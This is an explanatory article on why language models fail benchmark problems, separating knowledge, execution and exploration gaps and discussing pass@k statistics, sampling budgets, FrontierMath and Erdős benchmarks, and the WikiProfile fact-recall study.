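# Knowledge, execution and exploration gaps in language-model failures: definitions and operational tests

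## What are knowledge, execution and exploration gaps?

A language model can get a problem wrong for several reasons. It may lack a fact or skill that the problem needs (a knowledge gap). It may have everything the problem needs but use it unreliably (an execution gap). Or its training may have moved it away from solutions that an earlier version of the same model could still produce (an exploration gap). Researchers have studied all three under various names, mostly in separate literatures. The three-way division makes their results easier to compare, but no field has adopted it as a standard.

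Suppose three models try to find the area of a polygon whose corners all lie on points of a square grid, with 12 grid points on its boundary and 30 inside it. Pick's theorem gives the area as the number of interior points plus half the number of boundary points, minus one, which is 30 + 6 − 1 = 35. Each model gets one attempt at the benchmark problem, gives a wrong number and scores zero.

Suppose the testers then sample 200 attempts from each model. Model A never answers 35. Rewording the question, asking for more careful reasoning and training the model a little more on geometry exercises make no difference, but when the testers add Pick's theorem to the prompt, A answers 35 almost every time. Model A lacks the theorem, so the fix is to supply it, either in training or when the model is used.

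Model B reaches 35 in 60 of the 200 attempts. In most of the others, it writes the theorem correctly but omits the final subtraction and answers 36. Teaching B more geometry would not help. Taking a vote among its attempts would not help either, because 36 would win. Checking the formula against a one-by-one square helps because it exposes the missing subtraction.

Model C, like A, never reaches 35 in 200 attempts. Its developers had recently trained it on polygon problems that list the coordinates of the corners, and C now starts every attempt by making up coordinates. A copy of C saved before that training still gets 35 in 9 of 200 attempts, using Pick's theorem. Only the saved copy distinguishes C from A, because giving them the theorem might well lead both to 35. The developers can fix C by returning to the saved copy or by repeating the training in a way that preserves the older method.

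### Sampling and training

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Software draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses. For model B, p is about 0.3, so B fails about seven attempts in ten.

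The software's sampling settings also affect which solutions a model can produce. A low "temperature" makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be drawn, and a cut-off can exclude unlikely ones entirely. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated small reasoning models with only the 20 most likely tokens allowed at each step. Under this setting, a solution that needs a token outside the top 20 at any step cannot appear, even if the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would otherwise permit it.

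Training changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes this next-word prediction as the way the most common type of current model learns. The result is the base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions, and makes similar responses more probable.

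Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example solutions. The model generates a group of attempts at a problem, and a verifier (a program or judge that decides whether an attempt is correct) scores each one. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. In the version Lee and colleagues use, the group's mean reward is subtracted from each reward. They also add a penalty for cost, which this example omits. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

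Probabilities must sum to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. Usually the wrong answers become less likely, as intended. In C's case, the new training reduced the probability of the only working method for a kind of problem that the training did not include. Developers can detect such losses because they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and they can run and test any checkpoint like a finished model.

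### The definitions and what they are relative to

In a *knowledge gap*, the model fails because it lacks a fact or skill the task needs, so no tested prompt, extra sampling or light training recovers it. In an *execution gap*, the model has what the task needs but fails because it does not use it reliably under the test's conditions. In an *exploration gap*, the model fails because training moved probability away from correct solutions that an earlier checkpoint could still sample.

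An exploration gap is defined by the model's history, while the other two gaps are defined by its present state, so the labels can overlap. If C recovers as soon as a prompt mentions counting grid points, it still has the theorem, and its failure is also an execution gap caused by training. If the new training erased the theorem, C now has a knowledge gap, also caused by training. The exploration label is still useful in both cases because it identifies the old checkpoint as another way to repair the failure.

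Each of these labels applies to a model on a particular task, with a particular verifier and a set budget of attempts and help, rather than to the model in general. A label should also specify what "the model" includes. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that an ability absent from a bare model may appear once software around it adds tools, memory or checking steps. They cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, where explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. The verifier also matters because one that checks only the last number will pass an attempt by C whose made-up coordinates happen to give 35, and a badly written one may reject the correct answer "35 square units".

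The wording of a task can also hide an ability. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses Hu and Frank's comparison of two ways to test whether a model tracks subject–verb agreement. The first prompts the model to say which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The second compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires them to judge grammar, which is a separate skill.

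Lee and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one between knowledge and execution gaps, but apply it to points in the middle of a solution. A point is an "execution bottleneck" if the model could practically reach a correct answer from there by its own reasoning but does not do so reliably. It is a "knowledge bottleneck" if further reasoning alone cannot reliably access, reconstruct or use the required information. They classify each point by sampling continuations from it, eight per condition in their main analysis, and treat it as execution-like if any continuation succeeds and knowledge-like if none does. They acknowledge that finite samples cannot settle what is truly reachable. With eight samples, a point where each continuation has a one-in-twenty chance of success would look knowledge-like about two times in three.

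Lee and colleagues' distinction predicts which repair works. At knowledge-like points, cues such as "Wait, is that correct?" brought modest gains, hints from a stronger model brought much larger ones, and hints written for unrelated problems helped little. But a knowledge bottleneck is a wider category than a knowledge gap. It includes facts that the model has stored but cannot recall unaided, and it would include model C, since Lee and colleagues do not compare checkpoints. For mathematical problems, their hints mainly described a strategy, so recovery after such a hint shows that the model could use the help but not that it had lacked a fact. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require going through a whole bounded set of facts, instead attributes failures to completeness, awareness and application, and finds that missing knowledge alone does not account for them.

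Testers can also vary the help they give a model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, breaks a task into steps and measures success on one step when the model is given nothing, correct results for the earlier steps, or corrupted ones. Supplying the correct results is a form of oracle help, which means giving a model correct information to see whether it then succeeds. If a model fails a step unaided but passes it with oracle help, the failure came from something earlier, and it would be wrong to say that the model cannot do the step.

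### Why a score is only a floor

A benchmark score usually reflects one prompt format, one set of sampling settings and few attempts, often just one. A model that fails a problem under those conditions may still solve it under others, so the default score is a *performance floor*, a lower bound on what the model can do. The *competence ceiling* is the most the model can do under the best elicitation that a stated budget allows. Elicitation means drawing out ability the model already has through prompting, tools, repeated sampling or light fine-tuning. If answers leaked into the training data or the verifier accepts bad work, the default score can exceed what the model can do on new problems, and it is then no longer a valid lower bound.

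Sometimes the distance between floor and ceiling depends only on computing time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state a variable number of times before producing a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.

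*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses "floor" and "ceiling" in another sense, to describe repeated attempts under fixed conditions. The ceiling is the percentage of tasks that a model solves on at least one attempt, and the floor is the percentage it solves on every attempt. In one example, a model attempts ten tasks four times each. If it solves nine of them every time, its floor and ceiling are both 90%. If it later solves six every time and never solves the other four, it has lost capability. If it still solves all nine at least once, but none of them on all four attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% and the floor drops to 0%. This loss of reliability corresponds closely to an execution gap.

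### Competence and performance

The idea that behaviour can understate ability is much older than language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in real situations. His theory concerned an ideal speaker-listener, unaffected by memory limits, distraction or random error. Real speech contains many false starts and broken rules, so the linguist has to infer from it the system of rules the speaker has mastered.

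The psychologist Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) brought this distinction to machine learning. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb but has slipped, which is an execution gap. An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin has a knowledge gap, because they don't know the language.

Firestone's further examples show how to test for the difference. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but poor motor control could explain that, so psychologists measured how long babies look at things instead. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support. Similarly, a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Removing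 an obstacle revealed an ability in the babies, while in Nim's case it made it more credible that he lacked one. Elicitation tests on language models follow the same logic, and a null result is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers have removed more of the obstacles to showing it.

Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without the word "knowledge", which some readers would reserve for people. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They stress that a system can succeed without competence, like a student who cheats, or fail despite having it, like a well-prepared student who panics. They argue that researchers readily accept that a model's good score may not show competence, but much more rarely consider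 that a bad score may not show a lack of it.

They list interference inside the network as one cause of misleading failure. Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) can form a general method for the task and still do badly on new sums, because memorised answers compete with that method until further training removes them. Changing the prompt would not reveal this interference directly, so finding it requires examining the network's internal computations.

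Millière notes that the distinction between competence and performance is disputed even for people, since many linguistic theories outside Chomsky's school deny that competence is a radically different system hidden behind performance. He also doubts that the distinction transfers neatly to models. Human lapses often come from temporary conditions that an experimenter can control, while a mismatched test format is a fault in the test. He finds a closer parallel to human lapses in competing circuits of the kind just described.

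### Ability as behaviour under stated conditions

On another view, a model's ability at a task is just its chance of success under stated conditions, with no hidden capacity left to discover. Much machine-learning work proceeds this way, although Chomsky rejected such an account for language. He held that dispositions to respond could be evidence but never the thing being studied.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) places a task in a model's "null set" when the chance of success is below about 0.023, roughly the highest chance that is still plausible after 128 failed attempts. It counts a task as feasible when the chance of success is far enough above zero to rule out lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from capability, which requires only that this chance exceed a small threshold, typically between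 0.001 and 0.01. It also averages pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. No fact about the model determines which paper's definition to use, so a problem that it solves five times in a thousand can be counted as beyond its ability under the first, or within it under the second with a threshold of 0.001.

The strength of the behavioural view is that it requires testers to specify their conditions. "Ideal conditions" can excuse any failure if nobody says in advance what they are. Millière and Rathkopf recount such a dispute over letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Webb and colleagues found that models match or surpass average human performance on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled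 version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Whether counting is part of the ability or a separate obstacle to showing it depends on what the test was meant to measure, and further sampling will not settle that.

Models A and C show the weakness of the view. With a default prompt, they have the same near-zero chance of success, but they need different repairs. A defender can answer that the two differ under other conditions, such as when one tests their earlier checkpoints, and that "ability" only ever meant a full list of such conditions. This is a fair answer, and it leaves little disagreement between the two camps that a test could detect.

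The three definitions can combine ideas from the competence tradition and the behavioural view. They need the competence tradition's idea that one failure may have different causes, and that a default score does not reveal which. They also use the behavioural rule that every label is stated with its task, verifier and budget. They do not need Chomsky's ideal speaker. But a knowledge gap is still a claim about a cause, and behavioural tests can support that claim but not prove it, because a prompt nobody has tried may still work.

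The description "has what is needed but does not use it" can cover more than one fault. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss models that correctly predict what another person believes but then fail to act on the prediction. These models may lack the underlying capacity, have it but not use it unless prompted, or have it with no connection to how they choose actions. Models do better when prompts explicitly ask for the other person's view, which supports the second explanation. Testing the connection to action would require altering a model's internal representation of a belief during such an interaction, and Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that has done this.

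### Three meanings of "exploration"

An "exploration gap" refers to solutions lost through training. The evidence for such a gap is that an older checkpoint of a model samples correct solutions that a newer checkpoint of the same model no longer produces.

Reinforcement-learning researchers more often use "exploration" to mean the search during training. If every sampled attempt at a problem fails, as in the group of eight above, RLVR has nothing to reinforce, so the model doesn't learn a solution it never finds in training. Because training failed to add an ability, the older checkpoint fails as well, and going back to it won't help. The tests will indicate either a knowledge gap or an execution gap with a very low success rate. Worked examples or easier practice problems may help by giving training a first success to build on.

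*HypoSpace* (2025) applies a related measure to finished models. It asks a model for as many different hypotheses as the evidence permits and measures the share of admissible hypotheses the model produces. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, strong models of that year, covered only 60 to 70%, and their main fault was repeating hypotheses rather than giving invalid ones. This low variety might indicate an exploration gap, but determining whether training removed the missing hypotheses or the model never offered them would require an earlier checkpoint for comparison.

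The third meaning concerns agents, which are models that act over many steps by running commands, searches or experiments. An agent explores too little when it doesn't investigate its surroundings enough. *Search2Skill* (2026) lists a "missed search trigger" among its failure types, in which the agent answers from vaguely remembered facts when it should have looked something up. The remedy is a better policy on when to search, and older weights aren't particularly relevant to it.

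More investigation doesn't always help either. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), seven language models ran simulated gene experiments over 420 sessions and often failed to diagnose the underlying cause of a problem. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median reached the right diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. Among the five models that varied in how many genes they probed, that number was almost unrelated to success, with an average correlation of +0.04. The comparison is observational, and models may have run extra experiments when a session was going badly, which would hide some benefit. Still, the results don't support simply making agents investigate more.

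## How many failed attempts show that a model cannot do a task?

No number of failures can show that a model's chance of success is exactly zero. Failures set an upper limit on that chance, and each further failure lowers the limit. After 200 failures each, models A and C could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

### From one attempt to many

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

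pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a single attempt will fail 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 63% for 100 attempts and 92% for 256. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k is the expected share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this share "coverage" in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* and use it as their main measure of reasoning capacity.

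The formula holds only if p stays the same across attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes methods in which a model reflects on earlier failures or uses error messages to repair its code, since each attempt then changes the next one's chance of success.

Testers don't know p. They draw n samples and count the correct ones, c. Putting c/n in place of p in the formula gives a result that is too low on average when k is above 1. Mark Chen and colleagues published an estimator without this bias in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

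pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 10 samples, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 78%, while the simple substitution gives 67%. For the older checkpoint of model C, which answered correctly in 9 of 200 attempts, pass@8 is 31%. Testers who drew only eight samples from that checkpoint would probably have seen no correct answer and missed the only evidence that separates C from A.

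The pass@k estimator needs at least k samples per problem, and it is very noisy when the number of samples is close to k. With exactly k samples, each problem's estimate can only be 0 or 100%. For example, a problem with a 1% success rate per sample has a true pass@64 of 47%, so an estimate from 64 samples will be off by either 47 or 53 percentage points. Drawing several times more than k samples reduces this noise.

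### What zero successes prove

If the true success rate is p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. A model with a success rate above the bound would fail all n attempts in fewer than 5% of such tests.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
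| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies to a single problem and misleads when testers apply it to each problem in a long list. Suppose a model has a 1.2% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any given attempt. After 256 attempts at each, about 50 problems will still be unsolved by chance, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot solve any of them.

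The number of failures needed depends on the success rate that testers want to rule out. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* uses capability thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Ruling out a success rate of 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 300 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.001 would take about 3,000.

Very low success rates can still matter. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. The model solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts and needs 709 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still count that problem as within reach. But the number of attempts needs a limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue,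 Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that with astronomically many attempts, even tokens drawn at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. By that standard every model can do every task, which is why the definition of a competence ceiling includes a budget.

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a spread of plausible success rates, and updates it with the results. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a uniform prior by default, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. For a single problem with right-or-wrong scoring, the estimate after c successes in n attempts is then (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 10% after eight failures and 0.4% after 256. It comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. For very hard problems, a uniform prior makes the estimate too high. Hariri and colleagues also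 suggest using a base model's results as the prior for its fine-tuned version. This may reduce the number of samples needed to rank models, but it would be a mistake in a test for an exploration gap. That test is meant to show whether the fine-tuned model has lost the base model's successes, and this prior would use those same successes to raise the fine-tuned model's estimate.

Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian method that gives credible intervals. They ranked eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and counted how many trials each method needed before its ranking settled into the one found after 80 trials. On one set, their method needed about 44 trials on average and the pass@k methods about 70. But their reference ranking used average accuracy, which favours any method that estimates average accuracy, and with a uniform prior their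 method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. The result is a good reason not to rank models by pass@k from a few samples, but it has little bearing on whether a model can ever solve a particular problem. The credible intervals are more useful for that question.

### How an average hides the diagnosis

A model with 10% accuracy might always solve one problem in ten and never solve the others, or it might have a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, is 10% for the first model and about 65% for the second. The first model may have knowledge gaps on the other 90% of the benchmark, while the second has an execution gap on every problem.

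Stricter versions of the measure favor the consistent model. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines pass-hat@k as the probability that all k samples are correct, and G-Pass@k as the probability that at least a set share of them are. Pass-hat@10 is 10% for the consistent model and practically zero for the erratic one. Even a model with a 90% success rate on a problem has a pass-hat@10 of only 35%.

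Real models fall between these extremes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 problems from the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so four problems were solved in both runs. If GPT-5 Pro had a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem, the runs would have had fewer than one solved problem in common on average. This suggests that it solved some problems fairly reliably and others by chance, although the runs also used different software, which may explain some of the difference between them.

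Epoch AI's larger experiment ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 easier FrontierMath problems. A single run solved 29% of them, while 35% were solved at least once in two runs and 46% at least once in 32. If every problem had a 29% chance of being solved in each run, two runs would have solved about half of them and 32 runs practically all. Many of the problems must therefore have had a success rate near zero, which the single-run score could not show.

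### Predicting success at larger budgets

Running thousands of attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict pass@k at large k from small samples. On one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. The average failure rate across a benchmark usually falls much more slowly, because the hardest problems account for more and more of the remaining failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of success rates across problems itself follows a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a version for a perfect verifier, in which the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−α), where α depends on how many problems have very low success rates. Halving the unsolved share takes four times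 as many attempts if α is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if α is 0.25.

The most common way to predict pass@k at large k is to plot it on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line, which assumes a power law, and extend the line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the fitted points aren't independent, because they all come from the same samples, and that the power law may appear only at values of k larger than those tested. They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve, to the success rates across problems and calculate pass@k from it. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because whether an easy problem's success rate is 25% or 75% hardly affects pass@k at large k.

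They tested this on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). Their predictions came closest to the true values, while the straight-line method often predicted pass rates above 100%. But even 10,000 attempts cannot measure success rates below about one in 10,000.

The beta distribution has a more serious limitation for diagnosing failures. It assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so the predicted pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, whatever the data. The method may predict well how many problems a model will solve in 1,000 attempts, but it cannot test whether there are some problems the model cannot solve at all.

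*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that with n attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine only n facts about the distribution of success rates: the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the success rate on a problem. Adding more problems makes the estimates of those averages more precise but doesn't add new ones. With one attempt per problem, testers learn only the mean, and a mean of 10% is compatible with any pass@10 from 10% (the consistent model) to 65% (the erratic model). The paper proposes that researchers publish forecasts from fitted curves beside the full range of values that the counts allow.

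When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on a set of problems, each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new solutions, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the fifth. Epoch AI extended that decline and guessed that the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 50%, but it acknowledged that very slow growth without a limit would also fit. It then drew ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. GPT-5's average success rate on these ten is probably below 0.3%, and selection does not bias this bound because Epoch AI chose the problems before making the new attempts. But ten problems is a small sample, so the result is still consistent with about a quarter of the problems in that group yielding at least one solution in 100 more attempts.

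Epoch AI also estimated that all the October 2025 models it had tested would together level off below 70%. Newer models soon passed that level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same levels of a corrected version of the benchmark, though it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the correction.

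### Guesses, faulty verifiers and temperature

The more answers a model samples, the more likely it is to get one right by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts (pass@16). FrontierMath mostly avoids this problem because its answers are large integers or complicated expressions, but on many other mathematics benchmarks a model can reason wrongly and still get the right number.

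Yue and colleagues, who used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR, checked by hand whether correct answers were lucky. They took the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck matters most, and read the reasoning behind each correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR-trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. The models therefore solved most of these problems by sound reasoning at least once, but the AIME sample is far too small to show how common lucky answers are on hard problems.

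A verifier that accepts wrong work has the same effect as guessing. If it passes one wrong attempt in 200, a problem that the model can never solve has a 72% chance of appearing solved at least once in 256 attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark, HorizonMath, that accepts a formula when its value matches a known number to high precision. HorizonMath uses a language model to reject answers that merely write the number into the formula.

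Verifiers that reject good work are harder to notice because their errors look like inability. If the answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong and the measured success rate stays at zero however many attempts the model makes. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors and allowed for 10% in its 2025 analysis. According to the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), the later revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a far larger share, and scores rose across the board. GPT-5 may therefore have solved some of the problems it was recorded as never solving in 2025. Unsolvable tasks can also make a model look incapable. Another Epoch AI benchmark asks for mathematical objects that may not exist, and an estimated 10 to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

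Temperature affects the success rate. At temperature zero, software always picks the most likely token, so 200 attempts will be nearly identical and count as little more than one. Intermediate settings can also remove a solution. Suppose a model must choose between a wrong method, with a probability of 90%, and a right one, with 10%. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which would lower the right method's probability to 2.5% and raise the wrong one's to 97.5%. They also used a "top-p" value of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. The wrong method already exceeds that threshold, so the software would discard the right one. Raising the temperature brings the right method back but also makes slips more likely at every later step.

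### How the budget changes the result

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark on which the size of the budget mattered. It consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the official run, five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

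Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software around the model. Across all attempts, the model solved five conjectures. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
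| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs suggest that the rise from two to five came from higher spending per attempt rather than from trying again. Every recorded solution of the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so repeating the official attempt many times might not have found any of them. The amount a model may spend on each attempt is one of the conditions that determine p, just as temperature is. Conjecture 1 shows how arbitrary the cutoff can be. GPT-6 Astra disproved it during the official run because Epoch AI had metered its spending at another model's lower prices. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the cost as $405 and removed the result from the score.

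Epoch AI made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, but only two to five at each, so the failures are weaker evidence than they appear. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on that conjecture, and two failures with a rate of up to 78%. Pooling all 172 attempts would lower the bound on the average rate to 1.7%, but that is too low because the group includes only conjectures that had not been solved. Conjectures 548 and 571 would have been in the group if one more attempt at each had failed.

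The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes another system whose success also depended on spending, a set of proof-writing agents that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. On the harder of the nine, the success rate rose with the money spent. The simplest agent, a language model that retried after receiving error messages from Lean, could also prove all nine, but at a higher cost on the hardest. If the researchers had given that agent a smaller budget, they could have mistaken its failures for a lack of ability.

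Lean makes false successes very unlikely, but a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

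By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in proofs that OpenAI released together. At least twelve of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve in September were therefore solvable. But other systems or people may have found those solutions, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra could have found them with more attempts.

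## Is the knowledge missing, or is it stored but not reached?

Repeated failures on a question don't by themselves show whether a model's weights contain the fact it needed. A model may never name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet answer "the Boardwalk club" whenever it is asked where Oasis first played. It has stored the fact but can recall it only when the question names the band. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to introduce WikiProfile, a benchmark that tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it.

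### Ten questions about one fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the text. In the example, Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk club is the object. The object is the answer to a direct question, and the subject is the answer to a reverse question.

Each fact has ten questions. Two test storage by giving the model the Wikipedia text up to the object. One has the model complete the sentence, and the other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. The Wikipedia text imitates the conditions under which the fact probably appeared in pretraining. Four more questions test recall without that text, using a direct and a reverse question in two wordings each. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

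Calderon and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question and had another language model grade them. A question's grade, g, is the share of correct responses among those that the grader could mark as right or wrong. They then applied two criteria:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if g > 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions.
- A model *knows* a fact if g > 0.5 on all four recall questions.

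Models always answered the storage questions without "thinking" (writing text that works towards an answer before giving it), because a model that thinks might deduce a fact it had never stored. They answered the recall questions both with and without thinking. The combined results place each fact in one of five profiles. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected over 4 million responses. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for four of the models.

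| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 85.2% | 23.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 13.0% | 31.6% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 0.5% | 8.6% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 0.9% | 36.2% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

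GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. Failing to recall an encoded fact is an execution gap, though an encoding failure may be a knowledge gap. By this measure, most of the strong models' factual errors are execution gaps.

Obscure facts show the same pattern. GPT-5 had encoded 98% of the facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 91% of those from the least-read fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 78% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 53% in the second. Failed recall accounts for over four times as many of GPT-5's errors on obscure facts as missing knowledge, which researchers had usually considered the cause.

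Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making models larger improves storage more than recall, but in their results recall improved a great deal too. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures rose because a model can only fail to recall what it has stored, and the largest model had stored about five times as many facts. Among stored facts, the share that the model could not recall even with thinking fell from about 91% to 41%.

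### How far the definitions create the gap

A fact counts as encoded after one success, but a single failure stops it from counting as known. This difference would produce a gap between the two even if all the questions were equally hard. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each storage and recall question, 99% of the facts would count as encoded but only 66% would count as known.

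Real results are not independent, but the rule clearly affects how many facts count as known. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. In roughly three-quarters of the remaining cases, it still answered reliably in one direction. Those facts count as unknown, although a user who asked in that direction would have got the correct answer.

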